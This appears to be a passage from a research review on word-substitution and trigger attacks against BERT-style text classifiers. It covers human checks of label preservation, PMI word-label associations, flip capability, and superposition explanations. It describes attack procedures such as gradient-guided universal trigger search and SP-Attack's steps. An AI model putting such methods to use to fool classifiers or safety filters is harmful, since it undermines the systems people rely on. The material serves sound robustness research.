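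Xu, Zhong and colleagues conclude that the attacks in a way "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the review itself. When that happens, the model has classified the edited text correctly. But they also report that, for HotFlip and TextFooler, workers agreed with the original sentiment more often at the stronger setting than at the weaker one. If those attacks succeeded mainly by changing the sentiment, one would expect the opposite.

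One of TextFooler's film-review edits is an example of such cheating. The original says that Mick Jagger, Tom Stoppard and the director Michael Apted "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which the edit changes to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, but a reader who could make sense of the altered sentence might also label it negative.

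Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found in *Single Word Change is All You Need* that most edits keep the original label. They compared their own SP-Attack, which replaces exactly one word, with two earlier attacks. One of these, CLARE, draws its words from a masked language model. People rated each altered text's similarity to the original from 1 to 5 and said whether it kept the original label.

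| Dataset | Attack | Similarity rating | Label preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 3.40 | 80 |
| AG News | CLARE | 3.37 | 82 |
| AG News | SP-Attack | 3.47 | 87 |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 3.93 | 69 |
| Film reviews | CLARE | 3.96 | 83 |
| Film reviews | SP-Attack | 4.02 | 93 |

Similarity to the original is a poor guide to whether an edited text keeps its label. People judged TextFooler's edited film reviews to be closer to the originals than its edited news items, but the film reviews kept their label less often. This is probably because a single adjective can determine the sentiment of a short review, while the topic of a news item depends on many words.

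SP-Attack flipped 82.7% of BERT's correct labels on AG News and 93.5% on film reviews. If the sampled rates hold for all of these flips, about 72% and 87% of the texts had a valid one-word flip. Hauser and colleagues' figures were far lower, at 1% to 4%, and the gap remains large even for TextFooler, which both studies tested on AG News. The main reason is probably that Hauser and colleagues required every swap to keep its meaning, while the SP-Attack study only required the text to keep its label, which is the requirement that matters for the decision boundary.

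The label figures have no baseline because they don't include how often people would confirm the label of an unedited text. In Meng and Wattenhofer's test, people gave the correct label to only 90% of the original news items, so 87% may be close to the best possible result. The figures also apply only to edits that SP-Attack selected for fluency and similarity. Flip capability, the measure that Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues use to rank words, counts every flip, even if the edit also changed the correct label.

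### SemAttack's own test

Wang and colleagues tested whether the correct label survives the edit, using 50 original and 50 altered Yelp reviews. For each review, graduate students chose between the correct rating and the wrong rating the attack had aimed for. They were right 95.6% of the time on the original reviews and 93.9% of the time on the altered ones. For Chinese headlines, the figures were 94.0% and 93.7%.

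Each group has 50 reviews, so one review accounts for 2 points, which is more than the difference of 1.7 points. The sample is also too small to rule out a larger effect, because the margin of error on the difference is about nine points if each review counts as one observation.

People chose between two labels, which is easier than the original task of choosing among five. Wang and colleagues compare the human results with BERT's accuracy on clean reviews, but BERT had to choose among all five ratings. The easier test can still show that a large change in rating is an error. In one of the paper's examples, a four-star review mentions "only 1 bad experience". The attack changed "bad" to "worst" and "helped" to "served", and BERT's rating fell to one star. This is an error if people prefer four stars to one for the edited review, even if they disagree about whether it deserves four or three.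 The two-label test therefore supports SemAttack's targeted results, where the new label is at the far end of the scale, much more than its untargeted results, where a change from four stars to three also counts as a success.

Wang and colleagues also had people rate the language of 100 altered reviews from 1 to 5, where 3 means the rater could partly understand the sentence and 4 means the rater could mostly understand it. SemAttack averaged 3.52, BERT-Attack 3.51, TextFooler 3.36 and HotFlip 3.34. These differences are small compared with the spread of the ratings. Without ratings of the original reviews, we also can't tell how much of the awkwardness was there before the attack.

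### Filtering by vote, and by language model

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a benchmark that includes only edited texts that people have checked. Five people labelled each generated text, and it entered the benchmark only if at least four of them agreed and their label matched the original one. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), around 90% of the texts generated for AdvGLUE either changed the original meaning or left the annotators divided.

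Some of that 90% would have failed the filter without any attack. People often disagree about unedited texts too, as they did about the original SNLI pairs, so a rule that allows only one dissenter would discard some of those. The filter works well for producing texts with trustworthy labels, but the share it removes is larger than the share that attacks damage.

Human votes are expensive, so recent work has begun to use language models as judges. In *S1-Evo* (2026), which attacks models by adding misleading text rather than replacing words, GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-flash and DeepSeek-v4.1-flash judged that 96.75% of 400 attacked inputs had kept their correct label. This figure needs a check against human labels, because the edit can mislead a judge into reporting a change of label that didn't happen, or the judge can overlook a decisive word and miss a real change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026)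 compared language-model judges with human labels on a different task, deciding whether a model's response to an attack is harmful, and found the judges only slightly better than chance on average. Judging whether a film review is still positive is probably easier, but an audit of that task is needed to confirm this.

### The same swap can be valid in one task and invalid in another

Some of SemAttack's candidate substitutions change the meaning. In the Chinese headline "Interview: US visa officer interprets the essentials of student visas", the single character 美 stands for the United States, and its contextual neighbours include the characters for Britain, Japan, Australia, Russia and Germany. Replacing 美 with the character for Britain preserves the correct label for topic classification, because interviews about British and American student visas belong in the same category. The same swap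 would be invalid for a system that has to identify which country's visas the interview concerns.

In another headline, about a film whose tragic love story moved audiences to tears, the same character means "beautiful". Its neighbours there include characters that Wang and colleagues translate as "wonderful", "rotten" and "awful". All of these leave the headline in entertainment news, but some would reverse its label if the task were to judge whether it praises the film. Whether a candidate set is valid therefore depends on the task.

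Preserving the correct label is hardest in SNLI, among SemAttack's tasks, because the label depends on how two sentences relate. Wang and colleagues print nine SNLI examples, all with edits to the premise. In one, a man "in a red shirt" riding a bike becomes a man "in a golden shirt". The hypothesis is that "an old guy" wears a shirt on a bike. The correct label stays neutral because the premise doesn't give the man's age, but BERT changed its answer to entailment. The other eight edits also seem to preserve the correct label, mostly because the hypothesis doesn't depend on the changed word.

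Now suppose the hypothesis were "The man's shirt is red" and the attack changed "red" to "golden". The correct label would go from entailment to contradiction, and a model that changed its prediction accordingly would be right. Changing how specific a word is carries the same risk. SemAttack's contextual neighbours of "bird" include "parrot". A premise that mentions a bird on a fence entails that there is a bird on the fence, but not that there is a parrot.

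SNLI hypotheses average only seven words, so editing one word can easily change the correct label. SemAttack's main SNLI result comes from edits to hypotheses, but the human label test covered only Yelp reviews and Chinese headlines, so nobody knows how many of the changed predictions were model errors. The attack succeeded less often when it could edit only premises, and some of that gap may come from hypothesis edits that changed the correct label.

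### Small edits that should change the label

A model that ignored every small edit would be perfectly robust to adversarial substitutions, and it would also miss the difference between "riveting" and "baffling". Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, test for this kind of failure. They start from a text x, called the pivot, and consider all texts x′ within a small distance ε of it, each with its correct label y′:

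{ (x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε }

The distance d could be the number of changed words. Gardner and colleagues call this set the local decision boundary, although it contains labelled texts, not points where a model's margin is zero. A contrast set is a sample from this set. Experts write it by hand, typically making small edits that change the correct label. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it labels every text in it correctly. A model that labels 90% of texts correctly, with independent errors, would be consistent on only 59% of sets of five.

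The two kinds of edit detect opposite errors.

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label stays the same | correct | a boundary where there should be none |
| Correct label changes | no boundary where there should be one | correct, if the new label is the right one |

An attack counts every text in the right-hand column as a success. People must label these texts to sort them into the two rows, and those in the bottom row are still useful. With a new label, the "baffling" review becomes part of a contrast set, and BERT's prediction is correct if readers agree that the review is now negative.

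Editing the same text in ways that preserve its correct label and in ways that change it can also show whether a model's boundary is merely too close to the text or runs in the wrong direction. Suppose two numbers, a and b, describe a text, and its correct label changes only when a passes 6. The text starts at (5, 5). One model puts its boundary at a = 5.5, so it wrongly changes its label when the text is edited to (5.8, 5) but correctly changes it at (6.5, 5). A second model puts its boundary at b = 5.5, so it wrongly changes its label at (5, 5.8) and wrongly keeps it at (6.5, 5).

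Under an attack, the two models would look equally fragile, because both boundaries are half a unit from the text. Only the contrast edit to (6.5, 5) shows the difference between them. Moving the first model's boundary half a unit further from the text would correct it completely. Moving the second model's boundary by the same amount would prevent the flip at (5, 5.8) and make the model look more robust under an attack, but its output would still not depend on the one number that determines the correct label.

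## When a flip shows reliance on a surface feature

When a small edit flips a prediction, it is tempting to conclude that the model relies on surface features, which are properties of the wording that can change while the correct label stays the same. This conclusion needs four premises:

1. The edit left the correct label unchanged.
2. The edit changed only a surface feature.
3. That feature caused the flip, and not the text's closeness to the boundary or the oddness of the new wording.
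4. The model uses the feature across inputs.

Human labels can establish whether an edit preserved the correct label, and one-word edits usually do. The other premises need different evidence, and a single text whose prediction flipped provides little of it.

### What one flipped text can show

In the complaint about AAA, SemAttack changed "trip" to "voyage" and BERT's rating went from one star to five. "Voyage" is rarer and more literary than "trip", has a slightly different meaning, and may be more common in positive reviews of cruises. Any of these differences could have moved the margin, and so could the removal of "trip" itself.

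Further substitutions at the same position can narrow down the cause. If other rare words leave the rating at one star, rarity is not the cause. If deleting "trip" flips the label, no property of "voyage" is needed to explain the flip. Enough controls like these can identify what caused the flip in one text, but they can't establish that the same feature matters in other texts, because the gradient changes from text to text. A word that lowers the margin in one review may raise it in another.

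Closeness to the boundary is harder to rule out. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, masked 20 words of a text one at a time and measured how far the model's vector for the whole text moved. They tested two relatives of BERT on three datasets with three attacks. When they masked the words with the largest gradients, the vectors of adversarial texts moved 1.93 times as far as those of normal texts. When they masked random words, the ratio was still 1.88. If the instability came only from the words the attack had planted, masking random words should have produced a much lower ratio. The comparison is imperfect because 20 random words are almost half of a typical news item and so include many planted ones. The movement of a vector is also not the same as a change in the margin.

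Hauser and colleagues masked a random 5% of the tokens in adversarial news items, and the correct label returned for 63% of the items. TextFooler changes about 24% of the words in such items, so most of the masks probably fell on words that the attack had left alone. Many of these flips therefore depended on the rest of the text as well as on the new words, so it is risky to attribute a flip to any single substitution.

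### Is the new word's rarity to blame?

The surface feature could be a word's rarity, because attacks tend to insert rare words. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compared the words that four methods removed and inserted when attacking RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Two of the methods were simple baselines that replaced randomly chosen words with WordNet synonyms. One picked the synonym at random, and the other picked the synonym that most changed the model's confidence. The table gives the mean natural logarithm of each word's count in the training data, so a difference of 2.3 means that a word is about ten times rarer. Before any attack, accuracy was 93.4% on IMDB and 94.9% on SST-2.

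| Dataset | Method | Words removed | Words inserted | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Random synonym | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3 |
| IMDB | Most effective synonym | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5 |
| IMDB | Genetic algorithm | 6.5 | 3.7 | 47.7 |
| IMDB | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0 |
| SST-2 | Random synonym | 5.4 | 2.1 | 87.2 |
| SST-2 | Most effective synonym | 5.4 | 2.1 | 68.9 |
| SST-2 | Genetic algorithm | 4.4 | 1.9 | 40.8 |
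| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 57.4 |

Every method inserted rarer words than it removed, including the random baseline, which flipped few labels. Running text consists mostly of common words, so most synonyms of a word in a review are rarer than the word itself. On SST-2, the two baselines inserted equally rare words, but accuracy fell to 87.2% with random synonyms and to 68.9% with the most effective ones, so something other than rarity must explain the difference.

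In one SST-2 example, the effect of a word's rarity is hard to separate from the effect of its meaning. PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into one that was "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and RoBERTa's label changed from positive to negative. Both new words are rare, but they are also unflattering, and neither keeps the original sense.

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues also restricted attacks to substitutes as common as the original words. The attacks became much less successful, but the restriction also left them with fewer candidates, so the drop doesn't show that the attacks had relied on rarer words. A fairer control would remove the same number of candidates at random.

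Other attacks show that rare words are neither necessary nor sufficient to flip a label. Hauser and colleagues report that the median word BERT-Attack inserted occurs 344 times in the AG News training data, compared with 18 times for TextFooler and 4 for BAE. BERT-Attack flipped 79% of the labels, close to TextFooler's 85%, while BAE flipped 14%. BAE's strict similarity limit probably explains much of its low rate, but its very rare words were not enough to overcome that limit.

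People who attack a classifier by hand also depend little on rare words. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed 170 attempts by crowd workers to fool RoBERTa on film reviews. The workers' substitutes were on average about 1.8 times rarer than the words they replaced, compared with about 12 times for TextFooler. If rarity caused the flips, one would expect a larger frequency gap in successful attempts, but the gap was much the same in successes and failures, for both people and automated attacks. Attempts were somewhat more likely to succeed when they replaced words that mattered more to the model's original prediction (a correlation of 0.26). This fits the idea that a flip may depend as much on the word removed as on the word added.

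White and Arase (2026) tested large language models on a different task in *FreqBLiMP*, using pairs of sentences that differ only in grammar, such as "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and the same sentence with "these". For each of 67 kinds of contrast, they wrote versions with common words and versions with rare words, which occur at most about once in six million. Rare words made sentences much less probable for all seven base models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-4-31B. But the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence was more probable fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. A rare word lowers the probability of both sentences, so it need not change which is more probable. A rare word in a review likewise makes the text less expected without obviously favouring one star rating over another.

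The average loss is small, but losses are larger where the choice depends on knowledge of the particular word. For example, to recognize that "a bhikkhuni edifies herself" is grammatical, a model must have learned that a bhikkhuni is a woman. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found a sharp decline in performance from frequent to rare words, but it was designed to test how well models learn rare words from a known training corpus. Rarity therefore matters where it means that the model hasn't learned the word, which is different from the model treating rarity as a sign of a particular label.

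### Triggers that work on most inputs

One can show that a model uses a feature across inputs by holding the feature fixed and changing the inputs. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for universal triggers, which are fixed strings that push most texts towards a chosen label. For SNLI, they put a single trigger word, initially "the", at the front of each hypothesis. They averaged the gradient at that word over a batch of pairs and used HotFlip's score to shortlist replacements. They kept the replacement with the lowest loss for the target label and repeated the process on another batch. Because the gradient is an average, the search favours words that work on many pairs over words that work very well on one.

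The table shows how often Decomposable Attention, a small neural model, gave each label in the tests. For neutral pairs, the paper's table appears to swap two columns, so the order here follows the accuracies given elsewhere in the paper.

| Correct label | Added word | Entailment (%) | Neutral (%) | Contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.2 | 0.4 | 99.4 |
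| Entailment | sad | 0.5 | 94.2 | 5.3 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.1 | 98.4 | 1.5 |
| Neutral | none | 11.7 | 79.7 | 8.6 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.0 | 8.5 | 91.5 |
| Contradiction | none | 5.1 | 10.1 | 84.8 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 0.0 | 29.0 | 70.9 |

With "nobody" in front, the model labeled 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions. The word also reduced a third model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.9% to 0.5%, even though the search had not used that model's gradients. A few texts that happen to lie near the boundary can't explain a result this uniform.

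But a trigger doesn't always reveal what the feature is. For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues excluded words with an obvious sentiment from their search, which returned "zoning tapping fiennes". This string cut a recurrent network's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The network clearly responded to something in the string across many reviews, but the flips don't show what.

### Measuring a word's association with a label

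For SNLI, the training data offer an explanation. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, each producing one entailment, one neutral sentence and one contradiction for the same photo caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers' habits left clues to the labels. For example, a worker could easily contradict a caption by negating it or saying that someone is sleeping, and could write an entailment by replacing "dog" with "animal". A simple classifier given only the hypothesis got 67.0% of the labels right, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%.

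Gururangan and colleagues measured these clues with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / ( p(w) · p(c) ) ]

This equals log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ], so it measures how much more likely the label is when the word is present. Suppose the three labels are equally common and "nobody" occurs in 600 hypotheses, 500 of them contradictions and 50 with each of the other labels. The chance of a contradiction is 33% overall and 83% when "nobody" is present. The ratio is 2.5, so the PMI is log 2.5, or about 0.92. A word that is independent of the label has a PMI of zero.

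The raw formula gives rare words too high a PMI. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a ratio of 3 and a PMI of 1.10, which is higher than the PMI of "nobody". Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. The counts for "nobody" become 600, 150 and 150, which gives a share of 67% and a PMI of 0.69. The counts for the rare word become 101, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to about 0.007.

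Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI this way. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction, and "cats", "nothing" and "sleeping" were also in the top 0.1%. They also tried skipping the search and adding words chosen for their high PMI with contradiction. Accuracy on entailment pairs fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked".

The match is incomplete, since "adoptive", a trigger aimed at neutral, ranked at only the 27th percentile, and "conspicuous", aimed at entailment, at the 22nd. High percentiles are also weaker evidence than they look, because most words in a vocabulary are rare and smoothing leaves their PMI near zero. A fairly common word with a moderate association can therefore rank near the top.

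Word associations explained less of the result in question answering. On SQuAD, where a model picks the answer to a question from a paragraph, Wallace and colleagues tried to make a model answer every "when" question with "january 2014". Adding the date alone to the paragraph worked for 28.6% of the questions. Surrounding it with words found by the search raised this to 44.0%, but the best of 20 strings built from words that often occur next to answers reached only 29.1%, so the search had found something beyond simple word associations.

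Ordinary substitution attacks also move texts away from words typical of the correct label. For each word, Hauser and colleagues checked which label's training texts used it most, relative to their length. On AG News, this was the correct label for 67% of the words that TextFooler removed and 25% of those it inserted. Chance would give 25% with four labels, so TextFooler mostly replaced helpful words with uninformative ones. For words inserted by PWWS, the share was only 16%, so PWWS tended to insert words typical of a wrong label. On Yelp, which has two labels and a chance level of 50%, the share for inserted words ranged from 34% to 45% across the four attacks.

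An association between a word and a label doesn't make any single example incorrect, as Gururangan and colleagues point out. "Animal", for instance, really is a more general word for "dog". None of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so "nobody" may determine the prediction wherever it appears and still have little effect on accuracy over the whole dataset.

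### Why contradiction pairs resist

Triggers were much less effective on contradiction pairs than on entailment pairs. The most effective one cut the Decomposable Attention model's accuracy on contradiction pairs from 84.8% to 63.8%, while several words brought accuracy on entailment pairs close to zero. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models lean towards entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. A fixed trigger can't increase that overlap because it is chosen without regard to any particular premise.

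Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, offer another explanation, which is that contradictions contain more words that give the label away. The five words most closely tied to contradiction occur 312 times in total, compared with 128 for the neutral class and 57 for entailment. Adding a word to the front of a hypothesis leaves giveaway words such as "sleeping" in place.

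Both explanations assume that the model uses shortcuts, but a model that reasoned perfectly would show the same asymmetry if it read every added word as a new claim. A premise that contradicts a hypothesis still contradicts it with a claim added, but a premise that entails a hypothesis entails the longer version only if it also entails the added claim. The model would therefore keep its contradiction predictions and change many of its entailment predictions.

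### Does an added word change the correct label?

A serious objection to the trigger results is that a trigger adds to the content of a sentence, whereas a substitution can preserve it. Suppose the premise is that a man is playing a guitar and the hypothesis is "sad a man plays an instrument". "Neutral" is a reasonable answer because the man may or may not be sad. The same goes for "championship". Even "nobody" is unclear. Verma and Agarwal print the hypothesis "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside", which some readers might take as a denial that anyone is buying anything. Wallace and colleagues report no human labels for the altered pairs, so we don't know how many of the flips were errors.

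*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) seems to strengthen the objection. It lists "sisters" as a random trigger that cut accuracy on SNLI from 91.0% to 0.6%. If a random word lowers accuracy as much as "nobody" does, association with a label can hardly explain the drop.

But Arockiaraj and colleagues found "sisters" through a search without gradients. They drew words at random from the vocabulary, measured the model's loss with each one, and selected on that basis, so the result for "sisters" is little evidence of what an average word would do. The test examples were also all entailment pairs, so the fall to 0.6% is in accuracy on those pairs, not overall accuracy. The score counts only whether the model still answered "entailment", so many of the pairs may have changed to neutral, although the table lists the trigger as an attempt to reach contradiction.

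The study's handpicked triggers support the objection better. "Spaghetti" flipped most entailment pairs, cutting accuracy on them to 19.6%. Hardly any selection was involved, since the team had considered at most two candidates for each handpicked trigger. Few captions mention spaghetti, so a careful reader might well answer "neutral". The study appeared in 2026 but builds on the code from 2019, and its results are not evidence about current models.

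Verma and Agarwal ran the control needed to test this objection. They found triggers using one model and tested them on another, a small version of ELECTRA, which shares BERT's architecture. For comparison, they also added random words from SNLI's vocabulary, such as "road" and "hands". The table shows how often ELECTRA gave each label.

| Correct label | Added word | Entailment (%) | Neutral (%) | Contradiction (%) |
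|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 90.2 | 7.7 | 2.1 |
| Entailment | random | 71.2 | 21.9 | 7.0 |
| Entailment | trigger | 25.8 | 32.9 | 41.3 |
| Neutral | none | 7.3 | 86.7 | 6.0 |
| Neutral | random | 6.0 | 84.0 | 10.1 |
| Neutral | trigger | 0.6 | 25.8 | 73.6 |
| Contradiction | none | 1.3 | 7.6 | 91.1 |
| Contradiction | random | 1.4 | 7.0 | 91.6 |
| Contradiction | trigger | 0.6 | 15.8 | 83.6 |

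Adding random words lowered accuracy on entailment pairs by 19 points, and adding triggers lowered it by 64. The objection is partly right, since almost any added word lowers accuracy somewhat. Most of the predictions that random words flipped changed to neutral, as one would expect if the model treated the added word as an unsupported detail.

The neutral pairs are the most informative. Adding an unsupported detail should leave a neutral pair neutral, and random words almost always did. Triggers such as "cats" changed the predicted label to contradiction for 73.6% of these pairs. Most captions no more rule out cats than they rule out a road, so the added content can't easily explain the difference. The word's association with contradiction explains it more easily, because 96% of the SNLI hypotheses that contain "cats" are contradictions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.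 This is good evidence that ELECTRA used the word as a sign of contradiction across inputs.

A stricter test would compare words that add the same kind of content but differ in their association with the label. If the model predicted contradiction with "cats" but not with "ferrets", that would be strong evidence that it uses the association.

### Flip capability and the robustness measure ρ

Universal triggers are the most effective words that a search can find, so learning how unusual they are requires testing the other words too. Xu and colleagues, who developed SP-Attack, define a measure that covers a model's whole vocabulary. A word's flip capability is the share of correctly classified texts whose classification it can flip by replacing one word. They write this measure as κ, but we use f(w) because κ already stands for SemAttack's required margin.

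Take N correctly classified texts and a vocabulary of V words. Let A(i, w) be 1 if putting word w somewhere in text i, in place of one of its words, flips the label, and 0 if no position works. Then

f(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ A(i, w)

The robustness measure ρ is the share of all pairs of a text and a word for which no position works:

ρ = 1 − (1/(N·V)) Σ_w Σᵢ A(i, w)

The inner sum is N · f(w), so N cancels:

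ρ = 1 − (1/V) Σ_w f(w)

ρ is one minus the average flip capability. Suppose there are four news items and three words, and a 1 marks a flip.

| | "online" | "coach" | "of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip capability | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Eight of the 12 pairs don't flip, so ρ is 8/12, or about 67%. The average flip capability is (75% + 25% + 0%)/3, or about 33%, and subtracting this from 100% also gives about 67%.

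An attack that could use any of these words would succeed on three of the four items. Suppose instead that "online" flips only items 1 and 2, "coach" only item 3 and "of" only item 4. ρ depends on the total number of flips, which is still four, so it stays at 67%, but the attack would now succeed on every item. The success rate rises because it counts each flipped item once, however many words flip it.

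### Testing every word

Xu and colleagues measured flip capability for BERT by trying every word in the vocabulary at every position in 1,000 training texts from each of two datasets. On one graphics processor, this took 197 hours for AG News and 115 hours for film reviews.

| | AG News | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |
| Average flip capability | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| 95% of words flip at least | 6.5% of texts | 12.4% of texts |
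| The top 0.1% of words flip up to | 38.7% of texts | 49.4% of texts |

The fact that almost any word can flip some texts is weak evidence of reliance on surface features, because a feature that 95% of the vocabulary shares can hardly distinguish one label from another. On AG News, that 95% of words would contribute 6.2 points to the average of 9.1 even if each flipped only the minimum. The top 0.1%, about 30 words, would contribute only 0.1 points even if they flipped every text. Most of the flips that the measure counts therefore come from ordinary words.

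The likely reason is that the attacker can choose the position, so any word can replace the one that most strongly supports the correct label. Replacing "riveting" with "of" in a film review may flip the label because "riveting" is gone, and a reader of the edited review might also change their mind. Flip capability counts such flips too, since it ignores meaning. A useful baseline would be the share of texts that flip when a blank replaces one word. Only flips beyond that baseline would suggest that the new word itself has an effect.

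A text's closeness to the boundary probably contributes too. A faster method that tests only the most promising substitutions gives a ρ for film reviews of 86.4% on the training texts and 77.2% on the test texts. The model and vocabulary are the same, so the difference must lie in the texts. The training texts probably ended up further from the boundary than the test texts because BERT was trained on them, even though it labelled both correctly.

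The most capable words are better evidence of reliance on particular words, because they flip several times as many texts as a typical word does. SP-Attack exploits this in three steps:

1. Estimate the flip capability of every word in the vocabulary, using gradients, and keep the 50 words with the highest values.
2. Put these words at every position in the text and test a random sample of the results until 50 of them have flipped the label or none are left.
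3. Return the flipped text with the best combined score for similarity to the original and fluency.

SP-Attack reached an 82.7% success rate on AG News with only those 50 words, even though no single word had flipped more than about 39% of the training texts. Different words must therefore work on different texts. Each word may be a clue for one topic, so it would help flip texts about other topics but not texts about that one.

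"Online" is one such clue. Xu and colleagues noticed that inserting it repeatedly made BERT classify business news as technology news. The effect recurs across texts and always goes in the same direction, so BERT evidently uses the word as a sign of technology. It is less clear whether the word is a surface feature. A report that a bank is opening branches is business news, but if the branches are online, the report is partly about technology, and a reader might hesitate between the two labels. If the word only describes where a company published its results, the report is still business news and a flip would be an error, even though the model relies on "online" in both cases.

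## Why small edits cross the boundary, and what retraining changes

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why a small edit can move an input across the boundary. The model may have learned cues that predict the label but mean little to people. It may store so many features that they interfere with one another. Or its boundary may be irregular in places where it had few training examples. Most of the experiments use images or artificial data, so how far the explanations apply to text is partly unresolved.

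### Cues that predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well in the data but that a small change can add or remove. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it does not penalize a model for using them. The association between "cats" and contradiction in SNLI is one such pattern.

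The main evidence is an experiment that Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick another class at random, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until a network labels the image "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Store the changed image with the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
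4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The new network got 62.0% of the photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing. To a person, the training labels looked random, so the network must have learned from the small changes to the pixels. Accuracy was still 33.4% in a harder version, where each image got the label of the next class in a fixed order, so what a person could see in it always pointed to the wrong answer.

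This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Crawford and colleagues also built training sets from images that fooled one network but not others with the same design and training data. New networks trained on these sets scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Such images exploit a quirk of one network, and they are most common when the change is small. When each pixel could change by up to 3/255 of its range, 39.6% of successful attacks barely affected the other networks, compared with 0.2% at 8/255.

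*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the cues are small parts of patterns that people use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. "Online" may play a similar role in technology news. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the cues are in general. If they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

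### Features that share dimensions

Another explanation starts from how networks store features, which are properties of the input that a network represents as directions in the space of its internal vectors. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, so if a network represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and it works because most features are absent from any given input.

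Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, where each direction has length 1. The internal vector is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Reading feature j from it gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the sum is interference from the other features.

For example, a network might store three features in two dimensions, with complaint at (1, 0), praise at (0, 1) and travel at (−0.6, 0.8). The complaint reading is then the true complaint minus 0.6 times travel, and the praise reading is the true praise plus 0.8 times travel. A review with complaint 1, praise 0.3 and no travel gives readings of 1 and 0.3, so the classifier labels it negative. If an edit raises travel to 0.6 without changing the true complaint or praise, the readings become 0.64 and 0.78, and the label flips to positive.

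With more features, an attacker can combine many small overlaps. If 100 features each overlap with praise by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 raises the praise reading by 0.5. Ordinary inputs rarely activate so many overlapping features in the same direction.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on an artificial task. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes. The correct label is the class with the most evidence, so it can be recalculated after any edit, unlike the label of a Yelp review. The network compresses the input into a few dimensions and then scores the classes. When it had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When the number of dimensions stayed fixed, accuracy under attack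 fell steadily as the number of classes grew.

Stevinson and colleagues also used the overlaps between features to calculate which small change should be most effective. A gradient-based attack found changes very close to it, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This match is weaker evidence about superposition than the failure of all 1,000 attacks without compression. The network is linear, so the gradient of the margin between two classes points in the calculated direction whether or not any features overlap.

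For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained image transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that changes the prediction from truck to car also changes the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. With a two-dimensional layer, the overlaps between classes predicted these side effects well (a correlation of 0.89), but with ten dimensions they predicted little (0.16). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that robustness to attack was low at every width. Networks whose classes hardly overlapped were still easy to fool, so overlap between classes can't be the only cause. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but don't claim that it is necessary.

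Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, which leads a network to store more of them, the networks became more vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Conversely, training on adversarial inputs reduced the number of features per dimension, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features on average as robust ones.

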